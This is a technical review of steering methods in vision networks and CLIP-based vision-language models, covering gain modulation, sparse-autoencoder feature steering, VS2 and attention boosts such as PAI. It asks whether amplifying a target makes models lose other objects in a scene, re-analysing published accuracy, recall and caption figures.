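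Luo and colleagues did not measure how often the network recognized the tabby. The network gives only one answer per image, so each "spaniel" answer misses the cat, and the hit rate doesn't show which answers the spaniel answers replaced. Suppose that without steering the network answers "spaniel" to 20 of 100 such blends, "tabby" to 20 and something wrong to 60. If steering raises the spaniel answers to 60, the hit rate is 60% whether the extra 40 all replaced wrong answers, which would be a pure gain, or 20 of them replaced all the correct "tabby" answers.

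The false alarms are slightly more informative. If the network answers "spaniel" to a blend of a cat and a church, it has named neither thing in the picture. A rising false alarm rate therefore means that, in more of the pictures without the target, the network names nothing that is there. But some of those answers would have been wrong without steering too, and context loss, as defined earlier, concerns pictures that contain the target.

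A blend is also an unusual kind of clutter because the two animals occupy the same pixels at half strength, so each degrades the other before any steering. In the street scene, by contrast, the dog and the cyclist mostly occupy separate patches.

Lindsay and Miller also tested four photographs in a two-by-two grid, a more scene-like layout than their overlaid pairs. They replaced VGG-16's final layer with 20 yes/no classifiers, one per category, trained on ordinary single photographs. Without steering, the classifiers were correct about 64.4% of the time on overlaid pairs and 55.6% on grids, compared with 50% for guessing. Applying a gain at the last convolutional layer raised accuracy by 18.8 percentage points on pairs and 22.8 on grids. These increases are best-case figures because Lindsay and Miller picked the best strength for each category and layer. They scored only the attended category,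 which was present in half of the images.

Another test compared strengthening a feature with strengthening a location. The images held two striped patches in different quadrants, and the network had to detect a given stripe orientation in a given quadrant. Strengthening the filters tuned to that orientation mainly lowered $c$, while strengthening activity in the quadrant mainly increased $d'$. Lindsay and Miller's explanation is that the feature gain shifts the representation of every stimulus towards the target, even those that do not match it. The spatial gain suppresses the rest of the scene more directly. It multiplies activity inside the chosen quadrant by $1+\beta$ and activity outside by $1-\beta$, so at $\beta = 1$, the highest strength they tested, nothing from the other quadrants passes through the layer where the gain is applied.

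### Adding a signal or multiplying one

Konkle and Alvarez, in *Cognitive Steering in Deep Neural Networks via Long-Range Modulatory Feedback Connections* (2023), built a network for steering instead of modifying a finished one. They added feedback connections to AlexNet, an eight-layer convolutional classifier, and trained it to classify each picture twice, with the first pass adjusting the second. If a layer's activity is $x$ and the feedback signal is $F$, the second pass uses

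$$x' = x + x \cdot F$$

The researchers steered the network by replacing the feedback from its output layer with a chosen vector, such as its average output for pictures of churches. A scaling factor set the strength of the steering.

Konkle and Alvarez tested 3,910 sets of three photographs from ten categories. They placed two of the photographs side by side or overlaid them, and kept the third to supply a target that wasn't in the picture. The network with the most feedback connections gave the following results, with category averages as the steering vectors and the strength at 3:

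| Image | Target named, no steering | Target named, steered |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 24.5% | 68.9% |
| Overlaid | 5.1% | 51.8% |

The network reached 82.2% accuracy on single photographs, so steering recovered much of the accuracy lost by adding the second photograph. Accuracy kept falling at strengths above 4.

False alarms were negligible when Konkle and Alvarez steered towards the absent category. They attribute this to multiplication, which leaves a filter at zero if it doesn't respond to the picture. When they trained versions that add the feedback instead ($x' = x + F$), false alarms increased. Multiplication can't be the whole explanation, though, because the multipliers in both VGG-16 studies raised false alarms too. A multiplier can still amplify weak evidence, as when a shiny fork activates filters for keys. Konkle and Alvarez also trained their feedback to help classify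 whatever was in the picture and kept it within a controlled range, whereas Luo and colleagues trained theirs to favour one class.

Feature steering with an SAE resembles the additive version more than the multiplicative one, because it adds a vector along the dog direction even on patches where the dog feature was inactive. This suggests that SAE steering is more likely than the multiplicative method to make the model detect a target that isn't there. Visual Sparse Steering is the exception, because it multiplies only the features that are already active.

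Konkle and Alvarez's accuracy figures also cover only the category they steered towards. The network gives one answer per image and named the target in 68.9% of side-by-side images, so it can have named the other photograph in at most 31.1%. That limit is above the unsteered rate of 24.5%, so the result is compatible with either no loss of context or a complete loss.

Measurements of activity inside the network came closer to showing what happens to the unattended picture. In images that combined a face with a scene, the activity of units tuned to faces and units tuned to scenes depended on which of the two was the steering target, as it does in human brain regions. Comparing the two steered conditions alone does not show whether steering towards the face weakens the response to the scene or steering towards the scene strengthens it. Distinguishing these effects requires a comparison with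 the unsteered response, and even a weaker response might be enough for the network to recognise the scene.

These experiments show that amplifying a target's filters can improve its detection among competing pictures. In the VGG-16 studies, stronger amplification also caused more false alarms. Whether the competing pictures remained recognisable has still not been measured, although Lindsay and Miller's set-up was well suited to testing this. Each of their categories, which included toasters and artichokes, had its own yes/no classifier, so the model did not have to choose between them. They could have measured context loss directly by raising the gain for toasters on an overlaid image of a toaster and an artichoke, then running the artichoke classifier.

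## Do tests of feature steering in CLIP measure what happens to the rest of the image?

Tests of SAE steering in CLIP mostly don't measure what happens to the rest of the image. They usually check whether raising a feature changes the model's answer, or whether steering helps CLIP choose the one correct label. Neither check requires looking at the other objects in the picture. Some results are still relevant to context, because one group also removed features and checked what CLIP could still recognise, and another tried its method on photographs of whole scenes.

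### A score that rises as other labels fall

Joseph and colleagues wanted to know how precisely an SAE feature controls CLIP's output. They set one feature at a time to a fixed strength on every patch, and compared the probabilities that CLIP gave to about 5,000 words before and after. A feature's steerability is the squared change in probability, averaged over images and added up over words:

$$S_f = \sum_{v}\frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{I}}\big(\tilde P_i(v)-P_i(v)\big)^2$$

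Here $P_i(v)$ is the probability of word $v$ for image $i$, and $\tilde P_i(v)$ is the same probability after steering.

The squaring makes the score depend on how concentrated the change is. Suppose steering spreads all the probability evenly over $n$ words that had almost none before. Each word contributes $1/n^2$, so the score is $1/n$, which is 1 for a single word, 0.1 for ten and 0.001 for a thousand. Joseph and colleagues call a feature steerable if it scores above 0.10, which in this idealised case means fewer than ten words.

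The researchers sampled 12,000 features from the last layer's SAE and raised each to 150, the value beyond which the output stopped changing. Of these, 1,322 (11%) were steerable. About 100 were "perfectly" steerable, meaning that all the probability went to one word. Other features spread the probability over hundreds of words or barely changed the output.

A feature can get a low score without doing damage. The "apache" feature raised a group of helicopter words such as "aircraft" and "rescue", which is sensible for a helicopter feature. The score doesn't take meaning into account, as Joseph and colleagues acknowledge, so ten related words count the same as ten unrelated ones.

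High scores are a problem for the rest of the picture, because a feature can be perfectly steerable only if the probability of every other word drops to zero. Suppose CLIP gives an image 45% for "cyclist", 45% for "road sign" and 10% for "dog". Someone who wants the dog noticed without losing the scene might aim for a third each, but that result scores 0.08 and fails the threshold. Steering that gives "dog" 100% scores 1.2, and a third of that score comes directly from the drop in probability for "cyclist" and "road sign".

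The softmax makes the scores for all labels sum to one, so the score for "cyclist" can fall because another label's score rose, even if the image vector still contains the cyclist. The score therefore can't show whether steering a feature overwrites the rest of the scene or only raises the score of that feature's label. CLIP computes a similarity for every word before it applies the softmax, so the same runs could settle the question if the pictures had several labelled objects. A researcher would compare the similarities of the correct words before and after steering.

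Steering strength also matters. The count of 1,322 describes features at maximum strength, and a feature that erases everything at 150 may leave the cyclist intact at 10. Joseph and colleagues plotted scores against strength for a few features, but they used the same score, which doesn't measure what happens to the rest of the image.

They also found that SAE features reached about 550 of the 5,000 words, while CLIP's individual neurons reached about 50 in a sample of the same proportion. SAE features evidently offer many more targets, but these counts don't measure how selectively the features strengthen a target.

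### Removing a feature and checking what is left

Joseph and colleagues came closer to measuring the rest of the image when they suppressed features in CLIP. They used Waterbirds, an artificial dataset in which each picture shows a bird pasted onto a land or water background. CLIP has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background often misleads it. For each layer, they found the features that were more active on average when the misleading cue was present, by at least a margin $\tau$, and set them to zero. They then tested how well CLIP classified the birds, which are the rest of the image here because the intervention acts on the background.

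They did the same with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where CLIP classified faces as male or female and blond hair was the misleading cue. Both tests measure worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of class and cue that CLIP handles worst, such as waterbirds on land.

The choice of $\tau$ involved a trade-off. Under a strict rule, the researchers chose the value that gave the best overall and worst-group accuracy. Under a relaxed rule, they favoured the worst group and let accuracy in the other groups fall by up to 4%. The best layer and SAE for the worst group gave these results:

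| Test | No suppression | Strict rule | Relaxed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, worst group | 77.78% | 81.11% | 86.67% |
| CelebA, overall | 92.78% | 93.61% | 94.72% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 22.43% | 24.61% | 36.6% |
| Waterbirds, overall | 68.81% | 68.99% | 70.07% |

Suppressing randomly chosen features changed little in most cases, so the gains came from the particular features removed.

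The 4% is the maximum permitted loss, and Joseph and colleagues don't report how much the other groups actually lost. For CelebA we can partly work it out. The published percentages fit a test set of 720 photographs in four equal groups of 180. If that is right, the relaxed rule raised the number of correct answers from 668 to 682, a gain of 14. The group that started worst went from 140 correct to at least 156, a gain of 16 or more. The other three groups must therefore have lost at least two correct answers between them, a very small loss out of 540 photographs.

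The Waterbirds results are a better example of a hidden loss. With one SAE at layer 2, overall accuracy rose to 71.95% while worst-group accuracy fell to 21.65%. The paper's summary table lists that 71.95% beside a worst-group accuracy of 24.61% from a different SAE, which makes it look as if one intervention achieved both. Average accuracy can improve while accuracy on one kind of picture gets worse, and the same could easily happen with objects in the background of a scene.

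The effect of suppression also depended on the layer. It worked best at layers 7 to 9 for blond hair, and at layers 2 and 5 for backgrounds. Joseph and colleagues hypothesize, but did not separately test, that diffuse content such as a background becomes entangled with other features as the image passes through the network. If so, it will be harder to change one thing at a late layer without disturbing the setting around it.

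Their third experiment tested a defence against typographic attacks, in which someone writes a word such as "tiger" on a picture to make CLIP give that word as its answer. They zeroed 495 of the 49,152 features (about 1%), choosing those that became more active when text was added and others pointing in similar directions. On three sets of attacked images, accuracy rose from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, it fell by 0.7 percentage points.

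That 0.7-point change measures a side effect on content other than what was suppressed, and it is reassuringly small. But ImageNet accuracy covers only one label per photograph, so it wouldn't register if a cyclist behind the labelled dog became harder to recognise. It also doesn't show whether CLIP can still read a road sign, which the defence probably makes harder.

The attacked pictures do show competition between parts of an image. In the pictures that the defence corrected, CLIP identified the object once the text features were removed, so the prominent text had kept it from naming an object that it could recognise. Raising the text features would presumably hide more objects, but Joseph and colleagues didn't test this. The test would be easy to add because the images and the feature list already exist.

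### Amplifying whatever is already active

Visual Sparse Steering (VS2), the method of Chatzoudis and colleagues, amplifies the most active features in CLIP's summary vector $x$ without choosing a target. The SAE first encodes the vector and keeps only the $k$ entries furthest from zero:

$$c = \mathrm{TopK}_k\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,c + b$$

The dictionary has 3,072 features, of which $k$ is 64 for one CLIP encoder (ViT-B/32) and 256 for another (ViT-B/16). VS2 then multiplies the kept features by $\gamma$, decodes them, and subtracts the ordinary reconstruction. The difference $v$ is the steering vector. It adds $\lambda v$ to the original and restores the original length:

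$$v = (\gamma-1)\,W_{\text{dec}}\,c, \qquad x' = (x+\lambda v)\,\frac{\lVert x\rVert}{\lVert x+\lambda v\rVert}$$

We can prove that this pushes the vector away from the average. The offset $b$ appears in both decoded vectors and cancels, which gives the formula for $v$. Since $W_{\text{dec}}\,c = \hat x - b = (x-b)+(\hat x-x)$, adding $\lambda v$ moves the vector by $\alpha(x-b)+\alpha(\hat x-x)$, where $\alpha=\lambda(\gamma-1)$.

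On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, the best setting was $\lambda = 2.1$ and $\gamma = 1.5, which gives $\alpha = 1.05$. Ignoring reconstruction error, VS2 with this setting roughly doubles the image's distance from the average image before rescaling.

Chatzoudis and colleagues use this result to explain why the method helps classification. It also tells us what happens to context. Write the summary vector as the average, plus the kept features, plus a remainder $r = x - \hat x$ that the SAE failed to capture:

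$$x = b + W_{\text{dec}}\,c + r \quad\longrightarrow\quad x+\lambda v = b + (1+\alpha)\,W_{\text{dec}}\,c + r$$

Suppose the cyclist is too faint in the summary vector to be among the top $k$ features, so any information the vector holds about it is in $r$. Amplification increases the kept features but leaves $r$ unchanged, and rescaling then shrinks the whole vector, including $r$.

In an example with invented numbers, a vector of length 1 has three parts, assumed to be at right angles, with squared lengths of 0.40 for the average, 0.45 for the kept features and 0.15 for the remainder. With $\alpha = 1.05$, the vector grows to a length of 1.56. Rescaling it to length 1 leaves the kept features 31% stronger than they started and the remainder 36% weaker. The remainder here is a quarter of the squared distance from the average, which is realistic because the SAEs of Chatzoudis and colleagues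 left between 12% and 30% of the variance unexplained when trained on the dataset in question.

If the cyclist's features are among the top $k$, VS2 strengthens them by the same factor as the dog's. In a crowded scene, the method should therefore favour prominent objects over faint ones, with a sharp cut-off between them, even if nobody chooses the dog as a target. Where the cut-off falls in real street scenes is unknown, and it is less sharp than the algebra implies, because kept features such as "wheel" or "person" may represent part of the cyclist.

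Something different follows when the SAE reconstructs the image perfectly and there is no remainder. If we ignore the last linear and normalising steps in CLIP, the steered similarity with a label vector $t$ is proportional to

$$t\cdot x - \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}\,t\cdot b$$

With $\alpha = 1.05$, each label loses about half of its match with the average training image. Each label's deduction is the same in every picture, so whether "cyclist" overtakes "road sign" depends on how typical each is of the training images, not on the dog. If the SAE was trained on street photographs, for example, the label "street" would lose a lot, because streets are part of the average. Chatzoudis and colleagues consider this a benefit because removing common backgrounds makes the distinctive content stand out, but it is a drawback for someone who wants the whole scene described.

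### Gains on scenes, and the reliability gate

VS2 raised accuracy on all nine datasets that Chatzoudis and colleagues tested, as long as they trained the SAE on unlabelled images from the same dataset. They also trained a general SAE on three datasets together (CIFAR-100, the CUB-200 bird photographs and Tiny-ImageNet) and tried it elsewhere. These are some of the results for the ViT-B/32 encoder:

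| Images | CLIP alone | VS2, SAE from same dataset | VS2, general SAE | General SAE with gate (share steered) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.07% | 64.52% | 64.63% | 64.63% (100%) |
| SUN, scenes | 51.79% | 54.80% | 45.78% | 51.92% (7%) |
| Aircraft | 24.87% | 27.69% | 18.57% | 24.87% (0.1%) |
| EuroSAT, satellite images | 31.61% | 34.65% | 30.76% | 31.57% (86%) |

The SUN row is the most relevant because SUN contains photographs of whole places, labelled by kind of place. Recognising an abbey or a zoo probably draws on much of the picture, so the 3-point gain is mild evidence that amplifying the strongest features can leave the overall impression of a scene intact. It is little evidence about individual objects, because CLIP could label a street correctly even if its vector no longer matched "cyclist".

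With the general SAE, accuracy on SUN fell by 6 points. This is a measured loss on cluttered images, but poor reconstruction is the likely cause, so it doesn't show that strengthening one part of a scene weakens another. Chatzoudis and colleagues track reconstruction with the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which they compute for each image:

$$\mathrm{FVU}(x) = \frac{\lVert \hat x - x\rVert^2}{\lVert x-\mu\rVert^2}$$

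where $\mu$ is the average of the training vectors. At 0 the reconstruction is perfect, and at 1 it is no better than using the average for every image. The general SAE had an FVU of about 0.21 on CIFAR-100, where VS2 helped. On CUB-200 it was about 1.93, although the training images had included birds from that same dataset, and accuracy fell by almost 3 points. With an FVU above 1, the features being amplified describe the image so badly that more of them makes things worse.

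Chatzoudis and colleagues therefore added a reliability gate, which leaves CLIP's original vector unchanged whenever an image's FVU exceeds a threshold set from unlabelled training images. The table shows results with the threshold at the 99th percentile. On SUN, this gate blocked steering for 93% of the images and brought accuracy back to the level of CLIP alone. The gate mostly avoids harm by not steering, and it can still lower accuracy. On EuroSAT, a stricter gate at the 90th percentile steered 54% of the images and scored 30.39%, lower than steering either none or all of them.

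The gate would be a weak safeguard for context, because FVU measures error over the whole vector. Suppose the cyclist accounts for 2% of an image's squared distance from the average, and the SAE reconstructs everything except the cyclist. The FVU is then 0.02, which counts as an excellent reconstruction, so the gate would let VS2 amplify everything but the cyclist.

When each picture has only one correct label, measured accuracy can also rise because steering replaced one true answer with another. On CIFAR-100, one of the largest improvements was for the class "forest", where accuracy rose from 35% to 58%. CLIP's usual mistake on that class had been "pine tree". A picture of a forest may well contain pine trees, in which case both answers are true, but the benchmark counts the change as a corrected error. Chatzoudis and colleagues also report that accuracy fell for some classes, by amounts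 that were smaller than the largest gains but that they call "non-negligible".

VS2 became less accurate on CIFAR-100 when it steered more layers of ViT-B/16. Its accuracy was 68.08% when it changed only the last layer, 65.72% with the last two and 59.36% with the last three, which is below unsteered CLIP's 63.96%. Chatzoudis and colleagues suspect that the changes compound from layer to layer. A test that steers only the final layer might therefore underestimate how much context is lost when steering earlier layers or several layers at once.

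### Choosing which features to amplify

VS2++, the selective version that gained up to 21.44 points, works by comparing the picture with similar ones:

1. A separate encoder, DINOv2, retrieves the 50 most similar training images.
2. VS2++ divides them into images with the right label and images with any other label.
3. It averages the SAE features in each group and subtracts the second average from the first.
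4. It decodes the difference and uses it as the steering vector.

The largest gain, from 63.96% to 85.40% on CIFAR-100, relied on the true labels of the retrieved images. When Chatzoudis and colleagues instead used CLIP's most common guess for those images as the right label, the gain was 15.18 percentage points. They conclude that the SAE has plenty of useful features and that the difficulty is in choosing them, since some active features may represent background, texture or pose.

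A control in the same paper makes that conclusion less certain. It repeated the procedure without an SAE, subtracting the average CLIP vector of one group from that of the other. This gained 20.16 points with true labels and 15.01 with CLIP's guesses. SAE features added another 1.28 and 0.17 points, respectively. On Tiny-ImageNet, with the same encoder and true labels, accuracy was higher without an SAE (84.07%) than with one (81.55%). Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from knowing which similar images share the label, and much less from picking out individual features.

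Selective steering could also suppress context more than plain VS2 does. The images most like our street scene are presumably other street scenes. If the label is "dog", those labelled "cyclist" or "road sign" go into the second group, and VS2++ subtracts their average features. Plain VS2 only ignores a faint cyclist, whereas VS2++ would push the vector away from cyclists. This can only help on CIFAR-100, because every picture has one right answer, but it would probably do harm on pictures with several right answers, which Chatzoudis and colleagues didn't test.

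An even stronger version uses the test image's true label. It takes the ten images of that class that CLIP classifies most confidently and steers towards their average features. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 reached 97.5%. But because the steering direction is chosen using the correct label, a direction that made CLIP answer "dog" for every picture would still score perfectly on the dog pictures. The accuracy therefore measures how forcefully these directions can impose a label, much like a high steerability score.

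### What other tests put in front of the model

The main steering test in *Sparse CLIP* uses steering to replace the true label with a random one on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, in a vision-language model built on the sparse encoder. Answers are scored by how close they are in meaning to each of the two labels. The prompt asks for a short reply about "the main subject" of the image. A model that followed it perfectly would leave out the cyclist even without steering, so the score can't show whether steering removed the cyclist. Stronger boosts to more features corrupted more of the output, as measured by abnormally long answers, while a setting of 2.0 on one or two features worked with little corruption. This length check would also miss a short, well-formed reply that omits most of the scene.

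The same paper has some indirect evidence about context, from the effects of training rather than steering. Its sparsest encoder was better than an ordinary CLIP model at classifying single objects inside boxes (56.0% against 53.3%) but worse at matching COCO photographs with captions. It ranked the right photograph first for 41.8% of captions, against 45.5% for the ordinary model, and a right caption first for 57.0% of photographs, against 62.7%. The researchers suggest that their training leads the encoder to concentrate on the dominant subject, while COCO captions usually mention several.

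That explanation fits both results, but the paper doesn't check which objects the encoder misses. There is also some evidence against the idea that the encoder generally misses smaller objects. On POPE, which asks yes/no questions about whether objects are present, the vision-language model scored 80.7 with this encoder and 80.8 with an ordinary one.

Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, removed all context from the test. They gave LLaVA a plain white image, set one feature of its CLIP encoder to 50 on every patch, and asked it to say in exactly one word what the image showed. The score is the similarity in meaning between that word and the feature's label. In a second version, they also set all the other features to zero. Both versions are good ways to find out what a feature does by itself. Of 65,536 features, 18.84%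 were above average both in this score and in how well they matched a recognisable concept. Another 19.87% matched a concept well but steered poorly, so a feature that matches a concept well often fails to control the output.

Kulkarni and colleagues then used the scores to rebuild the SAE. They kept the 30,000 best features, deleted the rest, and added new ones trained to represent concepts chosen by the user. The average score on the white image rose from 0.203 to 0.250. They used real photographs to match features to concepts and to train the new features, but they measured the steering score used in choosing which features to keep only on the white image. That score can't distinguish features that overwhelm a scene from features that add to it, so they may have kept both kinds.

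Their work also shows why measuring context loss from the features alone could miss some of it. The original SAE had no feature for 27% to 45% of the concepts in two lists derived from ImageNet, although it was trained on ImageNet images. If it has no feature for "cyclist", only the model's answers can show that the cyclist has been lost.

*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) steers features on an empty image to have a language model explain what each feature represents. The image is empty so that anything the model describes must come from the feature or from the model's own guesswork. This setup can't measure context loss, because the image has no context.

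Most of the other designs need only modest changes:

| Test | What it scores | What would let it detect context loss |
|---|---|---|
| Joseph and colleagues, raising features | Change in the probabilities of 5,000 words | Pictures with several labelled objects, and each object's similarity before the softmax |
| Joseph and colleagues, removing features | Recognition of what remains | Raising the same features instead, and checking more than one object |
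| VS2 | Accuracy with one correct label | The same pictures and similarities as in the first row |
| *Sparse CLIP* | Whether a short answer moves towards a new label | Leaving the true object's features alone, and asking about the other objects |
| Kulkarni and colleagues | One word about a white image | A real photograph and a full description |

The suppression tests come closest to measuring what happens to the rest of the image, since they already score content that the intervention didn't target. VS2 would be the easiest to extend, because it changes only the summary vector and a researcher could score any number of labels against the result.

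A readout that follows individual patches needs an extra precaution, because a feature can be most active far from the image content that triggers it. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) found such features in CLIP in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*. Their "Despair" feature peaked on a patch of background floor, but tracing the activation back through the network led to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and the feature responded only when a frowning face was also present. To check such traces, they started from a blank image and restored patches in order of importance. Restoring the patches identified by the trace brought the feature back faster than restoring the patches where it had been most active.

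Han and colleagues checked the first 100 features of each layer by hand. Mismatches of this kind were rare before layer 9 and reached about 14% at layer 22, the layer Kulkarni and colleagues steered. The percentage rests on a small sample and personal judgement, but a researcher who checks for the cyclist only on the cyclist's own patches could still report a loss when the information is intact elsewhere. Features that depend on two things at once, as "Despair" does, also make it harder to say what counts as the target. Someone who raises a feature they have named "leash" might be strengthening the combination of a dog and a person, when they meant to treat the person as context.

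## Do captions leave out more when salient regions or image attention are amplified?

Captions left out more in one well-measured comparison. A method that makes LLaVA rely more on the image raised the share of real objects missing from its captions from 21% to 28%, while cutting the share of invented objects from 15% to 9%. The experiments below strengthen regions of the picture, attention to the image, or a general "object" direction, rather than a named SAE feature.

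### Amplifying what already gets attention

Sai Teja, Urlana and Mishra (2025), in *AGIC*, amplified the parts of a picture that a captioning model already attended to most. They ran the picture through the model's image encoder, took the attention weights that the class token gave to each patch, and averaged them over heads and layers. They then multiplied the picture by the resulting map and had the model caption the result:

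$$I_a(i,j) = I_o(i,j)\,\big(1 + k\,a(i,j)\big)$$

Here $I_o(i,j)$ is the original value at a point in the picture, $a(i,j)$ is the attention weight there, and $k$ sets the strength. This edits the picture, so it isn't steering in the strict sense. With BLIP-2, a VLM, the captions for two collections of everyday photographs scored as follows:

| Strength $k$ | SPICE, Flickr8k | CIDEr, Flickr8k | SPICE, Flickr30k | CIDEr, Flickr30k |
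|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.51 |

SPICE compares the objects, attributes and relations in a caption with those in captions written by people. SPICE scores fell with every increase in $k$ on both datasets. CIDEr, which rewards wording shared with the human captions, was highest at $k=1$ but didn't fall steadily after that. A caption can lose SPICE points by omitting content or by getting it wrong, so the decline could reflect more omissions but doesn't prove them.

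Sai Teja and colleagues suggest that a high $k$ dilutes the model's focus because it also amplifies less relevant regions. The formula points the other way. If a salient patch has weight $a_s$ and another patch has a smaller weight $a_r$, amplification changes their relative strength by

$$\frac{1+k\,a_s}{1+k\,a_r}$$

which grows with $k$. With weights of 5% and 0.5%, the ratio is 1.04 at $k=1$ and 1.43 at $k=10$. A higher $k$ therefore favours the high-attention regions more. If the captions get worse because irrelevant regions are too strong, the attention map must have been highlighting those regions in the first place.

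The same arithmetic suggests that $k=1$ barely changes the image. The class token's attention weights sum to one, so with 196 patches the average patch gets about 0.5% stronger, unless some step outside the formula rescales the map. *AGIC* doesn't include a run at $k=0$ with the same rule for choosing words, so we can't tell whether even this mild setting helps or hurts. The rule has to be the same because the four that Sai Teja and colleagues tried gave SPICE scores from 0.13 to 0.19 on Flickr8k, a wider range than they got by changing $k$.

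### The dog that the caption left out

Omissions were more common than inventions in the *AGIC* captions, although invention is the best-known fault of captions in this literature. Sai Teja and colleagues checked 50 images by hand and counted 12 omissions on Flickr8k and 14 on Flickr30k, compared with 7 and 11 inventions. It isn't clear whether they checked 50 images from each dataset or 50 altogether, so omissions may have affected about a quarter of the captions or about half. People who rated the captions from 1 to 5 also gave completeness the lowest average, 3.64, compared with 4.04 for correctness and 4.26 for relevance.

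These counts can't be attributed to amplification, because nobody checked unamplified captions of the same images for omissions. The captions were also limited to 30 tokens, and a short caption of a busy photograph will leave things out even without amplification.

One of the printed examples is close to our street scene. The photograph shows two men and a dog playing with a ball in the sea, with boats behind them. The caption mentions two boys, the ball, the water and the yachts in the background, but no dog. Because it includes the distant yachts but omits an animal in the middle of the action, this isn't a simple case of prominent objects crowding out faint ones.

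In another example, two men pose on the steps of a building with traffic behind them, and the caption is "Two men sitting on steps." This caption does leave out the background, but Sai Teja and colleagues classed it as vague rather than as an omission, so their count of omissions may be too low.

Only one example shows the same picture at several strengths. At $k=1$, the caption describes two young girls in floral dresses blowing bubbles in a grassy park. At $k=2$ and $k=3$, the caption is "A little girl blowing bubbles", which leaves out the second girl, the dresses and the park. A caption from a different model, LLaVA, without amplification, mentions both girls and the park.

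Amplification may not be why the second girl disappeared from the caption. The caption at $k=10$ mentions two girls again, which is hard to explain if stronger amplification makes captions omit the second one. The captioning procedure also picks words partly at random, and when Sai Teja and colleagues changed the rule for picking words but kept the same amplified image, one caption lost the dresses too. Generating many captions at each strength and counting how many mention the second girl would show whether $k$ was responsible.

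### An attention boost with a measured cost

Liu, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Paying More Attention to Image*, proposed a way to make a VLM rely more on the picture as it writes. At each new word, their method raises the attention score of every image patch $j$ before the softmax:

$$A_j \leftarrow A_j + \alpha\,|A_j|$$

This widens the gaps between positive scores, as in the earlier street-scene example, and narrows the gaps between negative ones. With $\alpha = 0.5$, scores of −1 and −2 become −0.5 and −1. The boost therefore raises attention to the whole image, but it also increases the contrast among the patches that already score well.

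The full method, usually called PAI, adds contrastive decoding, which compares each word's probability with and without the picture:

$$\hat p(y) = \lambda\, p(y \mid \text{image, text}) - (\lambda-1)\, p(y \mid \text{text})$$

With $\lambda = 1.5$, a word with probability 0.4 given the picture and 0.1 without it rises to 0.55. A word with probability 0.2 given the picture and 0.4 without it falls to 0.1. This makes LLaVA less likely to add a leash just because leashes often follow dogs in text. But it could also put an expected object such as "road" at a disadvantage, because its probability is high even without the picture.

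Most tests of such methods use CHAIR, a measure that Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018. It compares the objects that a caption mentions with those that people labelled in the image, and gives two rates:

$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{invented objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \mathrm{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with an invented object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

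Precision is $1-\mathrm{CHAIR}_i$. Neither rate counts omissions, so a model can improve both by describing less. *See Only When Needed* (Lei, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, without steering, 56.6% of LLaVA's captions contained an invented object when the limit was 128 tokens, but only 26.0% when it was 64. A method that merely shortened captions could therefore appear very successful.

Jung and colleagues therefore added recall over all the labelled objects. They captioned photographs from COCO with LLaVA-1.5 and averaged the results over five random samples of 500 images. SPARC in the table is their own method, described below. Volcano has the model generate feedback on its first answer and then revise it, without any steering.

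| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 unaltered | 84.70% | 79.46% | 81.99% |
| Volcano | 87.64% | 77.82% | 82.39% |
| PAI | 90.64% | 72.44% | 80.52% |
| SPARC | 87.72% | 79.98% | 83.67% |

PAI had the highest precision and the lowest recall of all the methods tested. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was slightly lower than unaltered LLaVA's.

Suppose a set of images contains 100 labelled objects and each object a caption mentions counts once. Unaltered LLaVA would name about 79 of them and invent 14 others. With PAI, it would name 72 and invent 7 or 8, so it would lose about one real object for every invented one it removes. That may be acceptable for someone who needs an accurate list, but it is a bad trade for a blind person asking what is in the street.

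This is a measured loss of visible content, but it differs from context loss as defined earlier because PAI boosts attention to the whole image rather than to a target, and the recall figure covers the main object along with everything else. Jung and colleagues don't break the loss down by object, so we can't tell whether small or distant objects disappeared more often.

It is also unclear how much of the loss came from the attention boost and how much from contrastive decoding, since Jung and colleagues tested them together. VCD, another method they tested, contrasts the picture with a distorted copy of itself and doesn't change attention. It lowered recall by 2 points, so a related kind of contrast can reduce recall on its own.

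Lei and colleagues did test the attention boost without contrastive decoding, and it had little effect: 54.8% of captions contained an invention, compared with 56.6% unaltered. But the full method also had little effect in their tests (54.0%), whereas in Jung and colleagues' tests it lowered the same rate from 54% to 35%. The rule for choosing words may explain some of the difference. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill-Time Intervention for Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, also tested PAI on LLaVA. It lowered the rate from 47.4% to 22.8% when the model always took the most probable word, but only from 50.2% to 43.4% when the model sampled words in proportion to their probabilities. The boost's effect evidently depends on the set-up, so Lei and colleagues' result doesn't rule out attention as a cause of the lost recall.

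### Attention that stays on the same patches

To find the cause, Jung and colleagues examined where the model attends as it writes. They reasoned that attention must move around the picture, from the dog to the ball to the cyclist, for a caption to cover many objects. To test whether the boost interferes with this, they had LLaVA-1.5 caption 3,000 images from DOCCI, a collection with very detailed reference captions. For each of the first 100 tokens of a caption, they recorded how image attention was distributed over the patches, averaged over all heads in layer 20.

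They then compared these attention patterns using the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how much attention has to move, and how far, to turn one pattern into the other. With the boost, the distances were smaller, and attention stayed almost fixed throughout the caption.

The formula for the boost may explain this. Some patches get high attention at every step, whatever the model is writing about. The boost adds the most to the highest positive scores, so it keeps favouring these patches and makes it harder for a patch that becomes relevant for only a word or two to get attention. In direct support of this, Jung and colleagues found that the boost markedly increased attention to the image's sink tokens relative to other patches.

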